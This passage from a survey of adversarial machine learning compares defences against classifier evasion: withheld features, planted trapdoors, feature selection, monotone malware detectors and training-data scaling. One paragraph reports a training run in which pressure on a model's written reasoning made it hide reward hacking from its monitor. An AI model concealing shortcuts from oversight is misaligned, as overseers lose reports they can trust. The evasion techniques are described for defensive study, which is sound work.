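The averages understate the damage because half of each stream came before the attack. If the phishing classifier was right about 93% of the time before the attack, an overall accuracy of 68.9% means it was right only about 45% of the time afterwards. Predict-Detect prevented most of this loss while using labels for 4.2% of the phishing stream with the same split and 2.5% with a new one. A single batch of 500 labels is 2.5% of the stream, so no system that responds to the attack could use fewer. The extra labels used with the same split came from false alarms.

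The older detector, an earlier method by the same researchers, counts close votes and withholds no features. It missed the attack on all four datasets. This was almost certain to happen, because the attacker had discarded the inputs that split votes, a step designed to evade this detector. The comparison is uneven because the attacker had no step designed to evade Predict-Detect.

In a longer test, the attacker returned four times after the first attack, probing the updated classifier each time. On phishing data, accuracy over the 100,000 inputs was 50.7% with no response, 93.1% for Predict-Detect with the same feature split and 94.7% with a new split. The older detector raised two alarms and reached 62.4%. Because the attacker started over in every round, this test can't measure how much it would have gained by reusing what it learned in earlier rounds.

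Withholding fewer features gave higher accuracy but more false alarms. With 10% of them hidden instead of 50%, accuracy rose on every dataset, mostly by one or two percentage points but by eight on the synthetic data. However, the system raised two alarms on the phishing data and three on the digits, though each had only one attack. Sethi and Kantardzic recommend hiding 25% to 50% of the features. How much accuracy is lost by withholding features depends on the data. When the 499 features of a spam dataset were split between two linear SVMs, the weaker one's accuracy was 95.9%, down from 96.2% without the split. On the phishing data, which have 46 features, it fell from 96.3% to 92.1%.

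### Noticing an attack and recovering from it

The column for the defender who had every label bears directly on the argument against informative models, although no one could get every label in practice. This defender's ensemble used all the features, and the attacker filtered its inputs in the way that was supposed to make attacks inseparable from legitimate data. By that argument, retraining should have failed. Instead, this defender had the highest accuracy on every dataset, after one attack and after five.

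The result for the Predict-Detect variant that kept its original feature split supports the same conclusion. This variant retrained the deployed model on features that the attacker had already probed, and on three of the four datasets it did about as well as the variant that split the features again. New features made a large difference only on the synthetic data (93.7% against 85.4%). So the simulated attacks were mostly not data nullification, even against a model that used all the features. The withheld features helped the defender notice the attack, but the defender could usually repair the damage without them.

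A defender might be able to detect attacks without withholding any features from the deployed model. An expert could check one input in 40, which also comes to 2.5% of the stream. If accuracy dropped from 93% to 45%, the expert would find five or six errors in ten checks instead of the usual one, and would need only 400 inputs to do so. The defender would still need a batch of labels for retraining. Sethi and Kantardzic didn't compare their system with spot checks.

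Spot checks look good here because half of the traffic is malicious. When attacks are rare, most checks fall on legitimate inputs, and withheld features become more useful because the hidden model can help choose which inputs the expert labels. In a further experiment on synthetic data, attacks made up 5% of the stream, and after an alarm the defender could label 25 of the next 500 inputs. Choosing them at random found about one attack. When up to half of the labels went to inputs on which the two models disagreed, about twelve of the 25 were attacks. The F-measure, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of blocked inputs that are attacks, rose from 0.66 to 0.84. With attacks at 10% of traffic, choosing labels by disagreement also beat random choice on the other three datasets.

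Rare attacks are also harder to detect. Suppose the two models normally disagree on 10% of inputs, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and disagree on 53% of phishing attacks, as the earlier pass rate of 0.47 would imply. The disagreement rate then has to rise by three points to set off the alarm, so attacks must make up about 7% of traffic. Sethi and Kantardzic halved θ to 1.5 for the streams with rare attacks. In their main test, they kept probes to 5% of the inputs during the exploration phase so that probing would not trigger an alarm. An attacker could presumably send real attacks at the same rate. That rate would limit a spammer, whose profit depends on volume, but would hardly affect someone who needs to succeed only once.

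An informed attacker could start from a genuine message, but could also set off false alarms to use up the labelling budget or plant misleading examples for the next retraining. Sethi and Kantardzic list interference with labelling and retraining among the problems they leave open.

### Planted weaknesses

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, also tried to make attacks detectable, but by planting weaknesses in a neural network instead of withholding features from it. They call these weaknesses "trapdoors". The designer chooses a label to protect, adds a fixed pattern to some of the training images and gives those images the chosen label, so that the network learns a shortcut from the pattern to the label. An attacker who searches for a small change that produces the label tends to find this shortcut before any natural weakness. The resulting image activates the network's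 internal units in much the same way as the planted pattern does, and a separate detector checks for this similarity.

Shan and colleagues assumed that attackers could inspect the whole network, including its weights, but not the training data or the detector. The detector was highly accurate against standard attacks, with little effect on ordinary classification, and it withstood several countermeasures by attackers who knew about the trapdoors. Shortly before publication, the researchers worked with an outside collaborator who designed attacks on the scheme's weak points. These attacks weakened the defense, and Shan and colleagues could offer only preliminary ideas for a repair.

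Predict-Detect wasn't tested that way. It has one advantage over trapdoors, though, because an attacker who stole the deployed model would find nothing in it about the withheld features, while a trapdoor is part of the network itself. Both schemes depend on keeping the detector from the attacker, which is in tension with Kerckhoffs's principle.

A similar problem can arise without an outside attacker. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in which a small training run, not part of any production model, put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Language about reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, fell by 61% over the run, while signs of such shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without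 mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the mentions stayed roughly constant. The adapting party here is the model in training. It doesn't have to probe anything or intend to hide, because training shifts it towards whatever scores well. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that when penalties depend on an imperfect monitor, more training can make a model better at evading that monitor. Leaving the written reasoning out of training protects it as a signal, somewhat as Predict-Detect protects its second model, because the adapting party gets no feedback from it.

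### Prevention or recovery

The technical dispute reflects a disagreement about what a defence is for. Designers who want more features in the classifier are mostly trying to stop attacks, or at least make them harder. Sethi and colleagues accept easier evasion in return for a better chance of recovery, which goes against the usual opinion in security. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) showed that this opinion is wrong under certain conditions.

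In their model, an attacker moves through a network from one machine to the next, collecting rewards. The defender has a fixed budget to spread over the connections, and the more budget a connection has, the more the attacker pays to use it. A reactive defender starts out knowing none of the connections. After each attack, this defender shifts budget towards the connections that the attacker used, taking past attacks into account as well as the latest one. Barth and colleagues compared the result with the best fixed defence that someone with complete knowledge of the system could have chosen. Over T attacks, the attacker's average extra profit against the reactive defender is at most

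B √(ln E / 2T) + B (ln E + v) / T

where B is the budget, E is the number of connections and v is the average of 1/w, with w measuring how hard each connection is to defend. The bound shrinks towards zero as attacks accumulate. With 100 connections and every w equal to 1, it is about 5% of the budget after 1,000 attacks. After ten attacks it is larger than the whole budget, so it guarantees nothing.

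Reacting can even be better than committing in advance when the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants. Suppose only one of 100 equally exposed servers holds data worth stealing. A defender who must allocate the budget in advance can only spread it evenly, which leaves the attacker with 100 times the return that the best defence would allow. A reactive defender learns which server is valuable by watching which one the attacker targets.

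Barth and colleagues emphasise that the theorem holds only if no single attack is catastrophic and the defender can move resources without penalty. A designer with tested features in reserve comes closer to meeting the second condition than the defenders against image spam, who had to invent new measurements while the spam was arriving.

In the model, the defender also sees every attack after it happens. A classifier's defender may not, because a successful evasion is an input that the classifier has labeled legitimate. A bank, for instance, may learn of a fraudulent payment only when the customer complains. Withheld features are meant to help detect these missed attacks. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer them to spot checks or customer reports. It also doesn't support secrecy as such, because Barth and colleagues assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defender has spent the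 budget.

The first condition limits recovery. In the streaming test, Predict-Detect waited for 500 more inputs after an alarm before it retrained. About 250 of those were attacks, and nearly all of them would have got through. An email provider can tolerate 250 spam messages. Barth and colleagues give stolen credit card numbers as an example of a regrettable but survivable loss for a business, but they warn that reaction is unsuited to catastrophic attacks, because there is no next round in which to apply the lesson. If a classifier is meant to block instructions for making a weapon, retraining it won't take the instructions back from someone who has already received them.

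## The case for more features: evasion costs more

A designer who can't tolerate a single successful attack can't rely on recovering afterward and has to make evasion difficult from the start. The usual advice is to use many features without relying heavily on any of them. The argument applies to targeted attackers, who lose something with every alteration. If the classifier relies on fifty features instead of one, no single change moves the score far, so the attacker has to make many changes and know which ones help.

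### Measuring the attacker's effort

Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, a paper that first appeared in 2015, compared two ways of putting a number on this effort. Hardness of evasion is the average cost of the cheapest alteration that gets a malicious input accepted:

hardness = average over malicious x of min { c(x′, x) : g(x′) < 0 }

Here x′ is the altered input, c is the cost of the alteration, and g is the classifier's score, shifted so that negative values mean legitimate. With yes-or-no features, c usually counts the features that differ, so hardness of evasion is the average minimum number of changes needed to get a malicious input through. For a filter that adds up weights, the minimum for each message is easy to calculate by making the changes that lower the score most, one at a time, until the message passes.

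Weight evenness needs only the weights:

E = (2 / (d − 1)) · [ d − Σₖ₌₁ᵈ ( Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ |w₍ᵢ₎| / Σⱼ₌₁ᵈ |w₍ⱼ₎| ) ]

Here d is the number of features, w₍₁₎ is the largest weight in absolute value, w₍₂₎ is the next largest, and so on. The fraction in round brackets is the share of the total weight in the k heaviest features. With four equal weights, the shares are 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, which add up to 2.5, so E = (2/3) × (4 − 2.5) = 1. If one of the four features has all the weight, every share is 1 and E = 0.

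Evenness is attractive because it can be calculated without simulating an attack. But Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear classifiers, computed both measures for each, and found almost no correlation. They suggest that evenness fails because it ignores the data. For example, a filter might have four features of weight 1 and flag any message that scores 2 or more. A message with all four features needs three changes to pass, while a message with only two needs one, although the weights are equal in both cases. Spreading the weights evenly therefore makes evasion difficult only if typical attacks score well above the threshold.

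### Feature cross-substitution

Counting changes also assumes that the attacker can't easily find substitutes for the features the filter penalizes. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, looked at spammers who write "cash" instead of "money", or "claerance" instead of "clearance". They gave each feature a class of admissible substitutes. In their cost function, deleting a word incurs the full cost, but replacing it with another member of its class adds no cost.

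This gives designers a reason not to discard features. Suppose "money" and "cash" both indicate spam, and the designer keeps only "money" because the second word adds little accuracy. A spammer can then evade the filter by writing "cash" instead. If the filter uses both words, that substitution doesn't help the spammer.

Li and Vorobeychik tested this on the Enron email collection with naive Bayes, two kinds of SVM and a neural network. They ranked 3,000 features by how differently they occur in spam and legitimate mail, and trained each classifier on the top 5 to 1,000. The number of features that gave the lowest error rate tended to be larger with a simulated attacker, whose queries and changes were limited, than without one. The attack could do more damage when the classes of features that could substitute for each other were larger.

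Li and Vorobeychik then used an optimisation program to choose the weights while anticipating the attacker's response. The program penalised the size of the weights, which normally drives many of them to zero. They found that the best classifiers had more non-zero weights as the attacker's query budget grew. This is good evidence for the usual advice, because the program could have produced a small model but produced larger ones as the threat increased.

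However, their simpler remedy reduces the number of features by merging each class of substitutes into one feature, which is present if any member is present. On the Enron data this often did better than two existing methods designed for adversaries, though it did relatively poorly on another spam collection. A merged feature covers as many words as the separate ones did, so the number of model inputs is a poor guide to how much an attacker can hide. The designer still has to guess the substitutes. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) extends the optimisation and reports that it tolerates some errors in the model of the attacker.

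### Choosing features with the attacker in mind

Designers often need a small model anyway, for speed or because they have too few examples to fit a large one. Ordinary feature selection keeps whatever gives the best accuracy on untouched data. Zhang and colleagues instead choose the set of m features, written θ, that maximises

G(θ) + λ S(θ)

where G is accuracy without an attack, S is hardness of evasion, and λ sets how much security counts. Trying every possible set would take too long, so their program adds features one at a time. In each round it tries every remaining feature, trains a classifier with it, attacks that classifier, and keeps the feature with the best combined result. It can also work backwards, starting with all the features and removing one per round.

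For the spam test, Zhang and colleagues started with 500 words from a public collection of about 75,000 emails. Each of five runs used 2,500 messages for training and 2,500 for testing. The attacker could change up to 20 words per message, and either knew the classifier exactly or had to practise on a surrogate model trained on 500 other messages. With false alarms fixed at 1%, they compared the share of spam caught using 100, 200, 300 and 400 words. Their method did about as well as ordinary feature selection without an attack, and always caught significantly more spam under attack, whichever attacker they simulated. But an attacker who changed 20 words got past the filter almost every time, even after practising only on the surrogate.

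The second test used malicious PDF files, described by how often each of 114 keywords occurs. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removing an object can break the file. Zhang and colleagues' method again did better in most cases, but the results varied more. Against the attacker with full knowledge, only a few differences were statistically significant. Against the attacker with a surrogate, the advantage was significant for sets of 23, 46 and 68 keywords, except when the attacker added three or fewer keywords.

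The PDF program mostly kept keywords that are more common in malicious files. An attacker who can only add keywords can't reduce those counts, but can easily add keywords typical of legitimate files. So the method was selecting for features that this attacker can't easily exploit, as well as for the number of features.

### The opposite result from relative distortion

Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, rejected the conclusion that removing features weakens a classifier. They objected that Zhang and colleagues had compared the total number of changes across models of different sizes. One change to a small model's input is a larger proportion of that input, so they divided by the size:

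relative distortion = Γ / f^(1/p)

Γ is the smallest change that reverses the decision, and f is the number of features. The value of p depends on how the change is measured: p = 1 for the total change over all features, p = 2 for straight-line distance, and p = ∞ for the largest change to any one feature, where the divisor is 1. Since every feature runs from 0 to 1, the result is Γ as a fraction of the largest possible change.

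The classifiers were logistic regressions, which add up weighted features and turn the sum into a probability. A penalty on the weights removed the less useful features during training. The data were handwritten 7s and 9s, ransomware described by its calls to the operating system, and malicious PDFs. The "security score", which is the relative distortion averaged over the three values of p, rose as the models shrank.

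| Data | All features | Features kept | Security score, compared with full model | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 7 and 9 | 784 | 100 | about 2 times | 1.5% |
| Digits 7 and 9 | 784 | 10 | 5 times | 4.5% |
| Ransomware | 232 | 10 | 3.5 times | 6% |
| PDF malware | 114 | 10 | 1.7 times | 0.3% |

The PDF result looks like a bargain, and the 10-feature ransomware model looks expensive. In absolute terms, though, Bao and colleagues' own digit results agree with Zhang and colleagues. The total change needed to fool the 784-pixel model was three times that for the 10-pixel model. (A threefold difference should make the small model's relative distortion about 26 times as large, but Bao and colleagues report a factor of four. The direction is the same either way.)

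One of their two reasons to prefer the relative measure is that useless features give an attacker extra room to evade the classifier. In their illustration, two classes differ on only one of two features, and an SVM trained on ten points per class tilts its boundary to fit noise in the other, which an attacker can exploit. This is a fair point against irrelevant features, though more examples would also reduce the tilt.

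Their other reason is that attacks on small models are easier to detect. The statistical distance they measured between altered and genuine inputs grew as the number of features fell. But the distance between two samples of genuine inputs grew at about the same rate, so the attacks did not stand out more relative to normal variation. Some of the growth also comes from the distance formula. Its similarity score divides the product of two inputs by the sums of their feature values, which gives 1/f for inputs whose f features are all equal. Going from 784 features to 10 therefore multiplies the score by 78 even if the attack is unchanged.

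### Three changes, or three quarters of the features

Both sides can be right by their own measure. Suppose a filter flags any message that scores 2 or more. One version has a single feature of weight 4, and another has four features of weight 1. The attacker's message has all of them, so it scores 4 either way. Evading the first version takes one change, which is 100% of its features. Evading the second takes three changes, or 75% of its features, because two would still leave a score of 2. The four-feature version is therefore harder to evade on the absolute measure, while the single-feature version is harder to evade on the relative measure.

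The relative advantage here is fragile. If the attacker could change features by fractions, both filters would require just over half of the possible distortion, and the difference would disappear. If the designer instead added six features with almost no weight to the four-feature filter, the attacker would still make the same three changes, but they would be 30% of the features instead of 75%, so the filter would be much weaker by the relative measure.

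The absolute measure is clearly closer to a spammer's real cost. Each changed word may lose customers, and the spammer has no reason to care how many other words the filter looks at.

There is one absolute measure on which the smaller digit models did better, namely the largest change to any single pixel. The reason is simple for a classifier that adds up weights. If the score is s above the threshold, and the features have room to move, then

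total change needed = s / max |wᵢ|

largest single change needed = s / Σ |wᵢ|

Spreading the weight over many features lowers the largest weight, which raises the total change an attacker must make. But if the extra features increase the sum of the weights, an attacker can evade the classifier with a tiny change to each feature. This helps someone altering an image, where a thousand faint changes may be invisible, but not a spammer, who must either include a word or leave it out.

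Neither measure fits malware authors very well. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) point out in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that the victim never looks at the program's code, so the size of the change hardly matters as long as the program still works. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) make the same point with two edits in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. An attacker can insert any number of instructions that do nothing, but deleting a single JavaScript tag may disable the attack. For these attackers, the cost of evasion depends on which features they have to change.

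### Features that are hard to change

Tong and colleagues call a feature "conserved" if changing it alone would break the attack. They looked for such features in PDF malware detectors and tested the detectors with EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a malicious file, then runs the result to check that it still does harm. EvadeML evaded SL2013, a detector with 6,087 features, on 84 of 100 malicious files. It evaded SL2013's successor, which merges features of similar meaning into 961, on 98, so merging features doesn't guarantee security either.

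Only 8 of the 6,087 features were conserved, but a classifier that used just those 8 was never evaded. Its small size alone does not explain this, because when Tong and colleagues selected 8 features with the same kind of penalty that Bao and colleagues used, only 3 were conserved, and the resulting classifier was easy to evade. The penalty keeps features that separate the existing examples well, and these often reflect what Tong and colleagues call attacker "laziness". For example, many malicious PDFs name no author, but an attacker can easily add one.

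A classifier built only on conserved features missed 11% of ordinary malicious files at a 4% false alarm rate. Such a classifier can also fail completely if the designer is wrong about what an attacker can change. Tong and colleagues showed this on another detector, with 135 features, 4 of them conserved. They rewrote the names of important tags in a hexadecimal code that the detector couldn't read, and every file got past a classifier that used only the 4 conserved features. A classifier that used all 135, retrained on simulated attacks that did not change those 4, still caught 98%. The retraining explains part of this result, but the result also suggests a better argument for extra features than the number of changes an attacker must make: the detector can still use them when a supposedly unchangeable feature turns out to be changeable.

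Gimenez and colleagues compared feature sets for detecting Windows malware. They hand-picked 40 features that are difficult to change, or at least to reduce, without the source code, such as the number of sections in the file, and compared them with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features. For each combination, they ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious programs that the detector had recognised. Robustness is the share of these programs that no attack got past the detector. AUC measures detection without an attack, where 100% is perfect and 50% is guessing.

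| Model | AUC, 40 features | Robustness, 40 features | AUC, EMBER | Robustness, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.7% | 93.5% | 88.6% | 0% |

The small set was more robust but less accurate with every model. An expert isn't strictly needed to choose the features. Gimenez and colleagues also took 1,033 attack examples and kept only the EMBER features that none of these attacks had lowered. A random forest trained on those features had an AUC of 95.2%, and no attack evaded it. The test attacks were of the same kind as those used to select the features, so a new technique might do better.

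Adding features can even make a detector easier to evade. The Android malware study *DMLDroid* (2025) tested detectors built on three different groups of features against an attack that altered only the permissions and message types an app declares. The detector that relied on those declarations caught 4.65% of the altered malware, while the other two were largely unaffected. Adding the vulnerable features to one of those two produced a combined detector with an F-measure of only 1.85%. The combined detector learned how much weight to give each group, but the weights had to add up to one, so it couldn't ignore the compromised group completely.

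### Detectors that added content can't reassure

Many attackers find it much easier to add material than to remove it. A monotone detector addresses this because adding features can only raise its score or leave it unchanged, so added content can never make an input look safer. Bao and colleagues suggested a simple version, which drops only the features that indicate legitimate behaviour.

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) tested monotone detectors on 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. The strongest attacker knew the detector completely and could add up to 100 pieces of code from legitimate apps, each time choosing the piece that lowered the score most. This attacker got every detected malicious app past Drebin, an ordinary linear detector, and past Sec-SVM, a version designed to spread its weights more evenly that was less accurate even before the attack. Even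 weights force an attacker to make more changes, but that gives little protection when changes are so easy to make. None of the attackers evaded a monotone detector.

The monotone constraint lowers accuracy because the detector cannot use any evidence that an app is legitimate. With the constraint, the F-measure of Herzog and colleagues' best design fell from 48.1% to 38.4%, and that of an older neural network fell from 37.5% to 13.1%.

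More features helped reduce this loss. A monotone detector can't flag a malicious app without also flagging any legitimate app that has all the same features and more. Herzog and colleagues found that this problem affected 32% of the malware with a vocabulary of 10,000 features. The share fell to 14% with 100,000 features, and to 3% when the detector could read every feature string in the app. In their own design, reading every string raised the F-measure from 35.0% to 38.4% with no loss of robustness.

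In the same design without the constraint, the wider vocabulary improved security less. It hardly hindered an attacker with full knowledge, whose success rate fell from 97.1% to 96.5%. The rate fell further, from 86.4% to 71.0%, for an attacker who tried random pieces of code and kept those that lowered the score. Even a monotone detector offers no guarantee against attackers who can remove or disguise the malicious parts, and Herzog and colleagues did not test such attacks.

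### Attackers with no particular input to protect

Hardness of evasion measures the distance from the attacker's ideal input, and an indiscriminate attacker has no such input. Extra features add little against this attacker, as with the eleven-feature filter described earlier. Of the 16 possible combinations, 5 pass the four-feature filter, and 1 of 2 passes the one-feature version, so an attacker who sends random combinations needs about three attempts instead of two. This small difference, compared with the threefold advantage in changes, is consistent with the nearly equal success rates that Sethi and colleagues reported.

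Real attackers are rarely so indifferent, but some come close. In a "reverse mimicry" attack, the attacker inserts a malicious script into a legitimate PDF instead of disguising a malicious file. Most of the features have legitimate values from the start, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the detector. Tong and colleagues tested 376 working files of this kind on detectors they had successfully retrained against EvadeML, and the files defeated most of those detectors.

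Only the features that the script itself requires constrain this attacker, however many others the detector measures. Even the conserved features failed on a fair number of the files, because SL2013 and its successor record only the more common places in a PDF's structure, and the attackers had put their JavaScript in places that neither detector recorded.

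## The case for more training examples

Extra examples give a classifier more accurate weights. Researchers have studied whether these weights also make it harder to fool, mostly with images and mostly for an attacker who can change every feature, but each one only slightly.

### Why resisting small changes takes more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that a classifier can need far more examples to resist such an attacker than to be accurate on ordinary inputs. In their main model each input has d features, and the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is

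x = yθ + σz

where θ is the centre of the +1 class, z is random noise drawn separately for each feature from a standard normal distribution, and σ is the size of the noise. The length of θ is √d, so a typical feature carries a signal of about 1. The learner doesn't know θ and has to estimate it from n labelled examples. The attacker may then change each feature of a new input by at most ε.

Schmidt and colleagues let the noise be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4). One example is then enough, with high probability, for a classifier that errs on at most 1% of ordinary inputs. For attacked inputs they proved two bounds, in which C and c are constants:

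n ≥ C ε² √d is enough for an error of at most 1%

n ≤ c ε² √d / log d leaves an error of almost 1/2

The first result holds for values of ε up to 1/4, except very small ones, for which a single example is enough. The second result holds for every possible learning algorithm. An error of 1/2 is no better than always giving the same answer. If d rises from 100 to 10,000, √d rises from 10 to 100, so the number of examples that is enough grows tenfold. The number that is certainly too few grows about fivefold, because √d is divided by log d, which doubles.

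Suppose an input has 10,000 features, each with a signal of +1 or −1 and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single labelled example shows the correct sign of any one feature only 58% of the time. But a classifier that uses this example as its weights combines all 10,000 features. Its score for a new input averages 10,000 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so it is almost never wrong. The weights are mostly noise, and their average size is about 4. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.25 against the sign of its weight therefore lowers the score by about 10,200, enough to cancel the average score, although the shift is only a twentieth of the ordinary noise. If the weights are instead the average of ten examples, much of the noise cancels out, and the same attack lowers the score by only about 3,800.

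A better algorithm can't avoid the lower bound, because the uncertainty comes from the data. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is a shrunken average of those examples. As far as the learner can tell, new inputs from one class are spread around this estimate and inputs from the other class around its negative. When n is small, the estimate is small in every feature, so the attacker can subtract it from inputs in one class and add it to inputs in the other. Both classes then look the same to anyone who has only those examples. The attacker needs the training examples but no queries, and the same change works against any classifier trained on them, so the weakness doesn't depend on what a deployed model leaks.

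The comparison between 100 and 10,000 features is not an argument for small models, because the noise per feature, σ, grows with d in the data model, which keeps ordinary classification equally easy at every size. If a designer adds features that are as clean as the existing ones, σ stays the same, and averaging a fixed number of examples is enough however many features there are. Schmidt and colleagues also note that real data may be less noisy than their model assumes, or that a learner may already know something about θ.

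The result changes for yes-or-no features. In a second model, every feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more than half of the time. Classifiers that only add up weighted features again need on the order of √d examples to resist small changes. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough. In experiments, rounding helped on handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on colour photographs. It wouldn't help against a spammer, who adds whole words. The theorems cover attackers who make many tiny changes, so they provide little information about attackers who make a few large ones.

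Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of three image collections. On the largest, with more than 600,000 images of house numbers, accuracy on unaltered images levelled off with far fewer examples than accuracy on attacked ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, one network learned to classify its training images almost perfectly even under attack, but it classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, compared with about 87% of unaltered ones. The network had learned to resist attacks on its training images but often failed to resist them on new images, and more examples should reduce that kind of failure.

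### Adversarial training and synthetic images

That network came from adversarial training, the standard way to make an image classifier resist small changes. The designer attacks the classifier during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway:

minimise over w: Σᵢ max { loss(w; x′, yᵢ) : no pixel of x′ differs from xᵢ by more than ε }

Here w is the network's weights, xᵢ is a training image and yᵢ is its correct label. The inner maximum is the attacker's best altered image, which the training program can only approximate. For each pixel, the program finds which direction of change would increase the loss, moves the pixel a small step that way, and pulls it back if it has moved further than ε. It repeats this about ten times, then adjusts the weights to classify the altered image correctly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson,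 Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that such a training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

On CIFAR-10, researchers usually set ε to 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to white. They then run AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly. Adversarial training uses examples of attacks, as Lowd and Meek did when they retrained their spam filters on padded messages, but the designer generates the attacks and updates them as the classifier changes.

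More examples don't always require more labelling. In the two-class model, one labelled example is enough to train a classifier that is right 99% of the time on ordinary inputs. That classifier can label a large unlabelled collection, and averaging the newly labelled examples then gives much better weights. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) cites later work that used this method, called robust self-training, to reduce error on attacked inputs without increasing it on ordinary ones.

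For images, the largest documented gains have come from synthetic data. Designers train a diffusion model, which learns to produce images by removing noise step by step, and add its output to the training set. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, collected these results for CIFAR-10:

| Synthetic images | Network | Accuracy on untouched images | Robust accuracy |
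|---|---|---|---|
| none | residual, 34 layers | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| 1 million | residual, 28 layers | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| 20 million | residual, 28 layers | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| 50 million | residual, 70 layers | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 50 million | transformer | 94.4% | 71.3% |

The rows with larger image sets also used larger networks or longer training. The closest comparison is between the two 28-layer networks. The second used twenty times as many synthetic images and scored four percentage points higher. It also trained six times as long, but doubling the training time with one million images had added only 0.6 points. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, Huang and colleagues added four million synthetic images to the training of two networks. With ε at 4/255, robust accuracy rose from 49.4% to 54.3% for one and from 51.6% to 54.9% for the other.

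Synthetic images help on CIFAR-10, which is odd because the diffusion model learned from the same photographs as the classifier. Even 50 million synthetic images add no new photographs, so much of the apparent benefit of more examples comes from using the same data more fully. Huang and colleagues went further, training the classifier's internal activity to match that of the diffusion model. Without any synthetic images, this raised the 34-layer network's robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7%. With 50 million, it raised the transformer's to 72.0%. On this benchmark, at least, models that use more of the available information are harder to fool.

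### How far more data can go

Progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% robust accuracy in 2024 with 300 million synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the public leaderboard RobustBench in July 2026 and found that the best model against the same attack reached 75.28%, and that every model on that track dated from 2024 or earlier. Even this model fails on about a quarter of the images when an attacker may change each pixel by about 3%. Its accuracy on untouched images is 93.6%, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%. Across the track, robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on untouched images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

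Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict what further growth would bring. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted the formula

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E doesn't. The fit implied that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Getting there with the methods of 2024 would have taken about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the best chips then available.

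B and E both depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones, and so does the best way to use additional computing. With poor images, it was better to use most of it for a larger network, while with good images it was best to increase the size of the network and the amount of data at roughly the same rate.

In a small study, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly. In the rest, the attack on Bartoldson and colleagues' best network had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. This resembles Sethi and colleagues' prediction that the attacks which still succeed against an informative model are the ones that look genuine. But only about a tenth of the images were changed this much, while the network failed on about a quarter, so a better classifier could still avoid most of its mistakes.

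### Bigger collections and fixed distortions

Most image classifiers never go through adversarial training, and for them the effect of data is harder to isolate. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered test images in six ways, including colour shifts, geometric patterns laid over the picture, and artistic renderings of the same objects. The attack success rate was the share of images that a model classified correctly before the change and wrongly after it. Averaged over the six kinds of change, it followed

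attack success (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 log₁₀(number of training images)

which gives about 36% for the smallest training sets and 23% for the largest.

This seems to show that robustness improves steadily with more data, but models trained on more data also tend to be larger (the correlation was 0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, a tenfold increase in data lowered attack success by only 0.46 percentage points, while a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 12.5. Over the full range of training sets, the separate effect of data is about two of the apparent thirteen points. The two effects can't be fully separated, because nobody trains a very large model on very little data. Among models of one family with the same architecture, those trained on more images almost always resisted attacks better.

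Careful selection of the images seems to have mattered more than their number. The most robust model was the largest version of DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million curated images and had an attack success rate of 10.3%. SigLIP2, a model of nearly the same size, was trained on about 155 times as many images but had a slightly higher attack success rate. The two models also learned in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curation.

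None of these attacks were adapted to the model. Zimmerli and colleagues applied the same kinds of distortion to every classifier, so the results measure tolerance of unusual images more than resistance to an adaptive adversary. Graham-Cumming's first attack on POPFile, which used no feedback, was the same kind of test.

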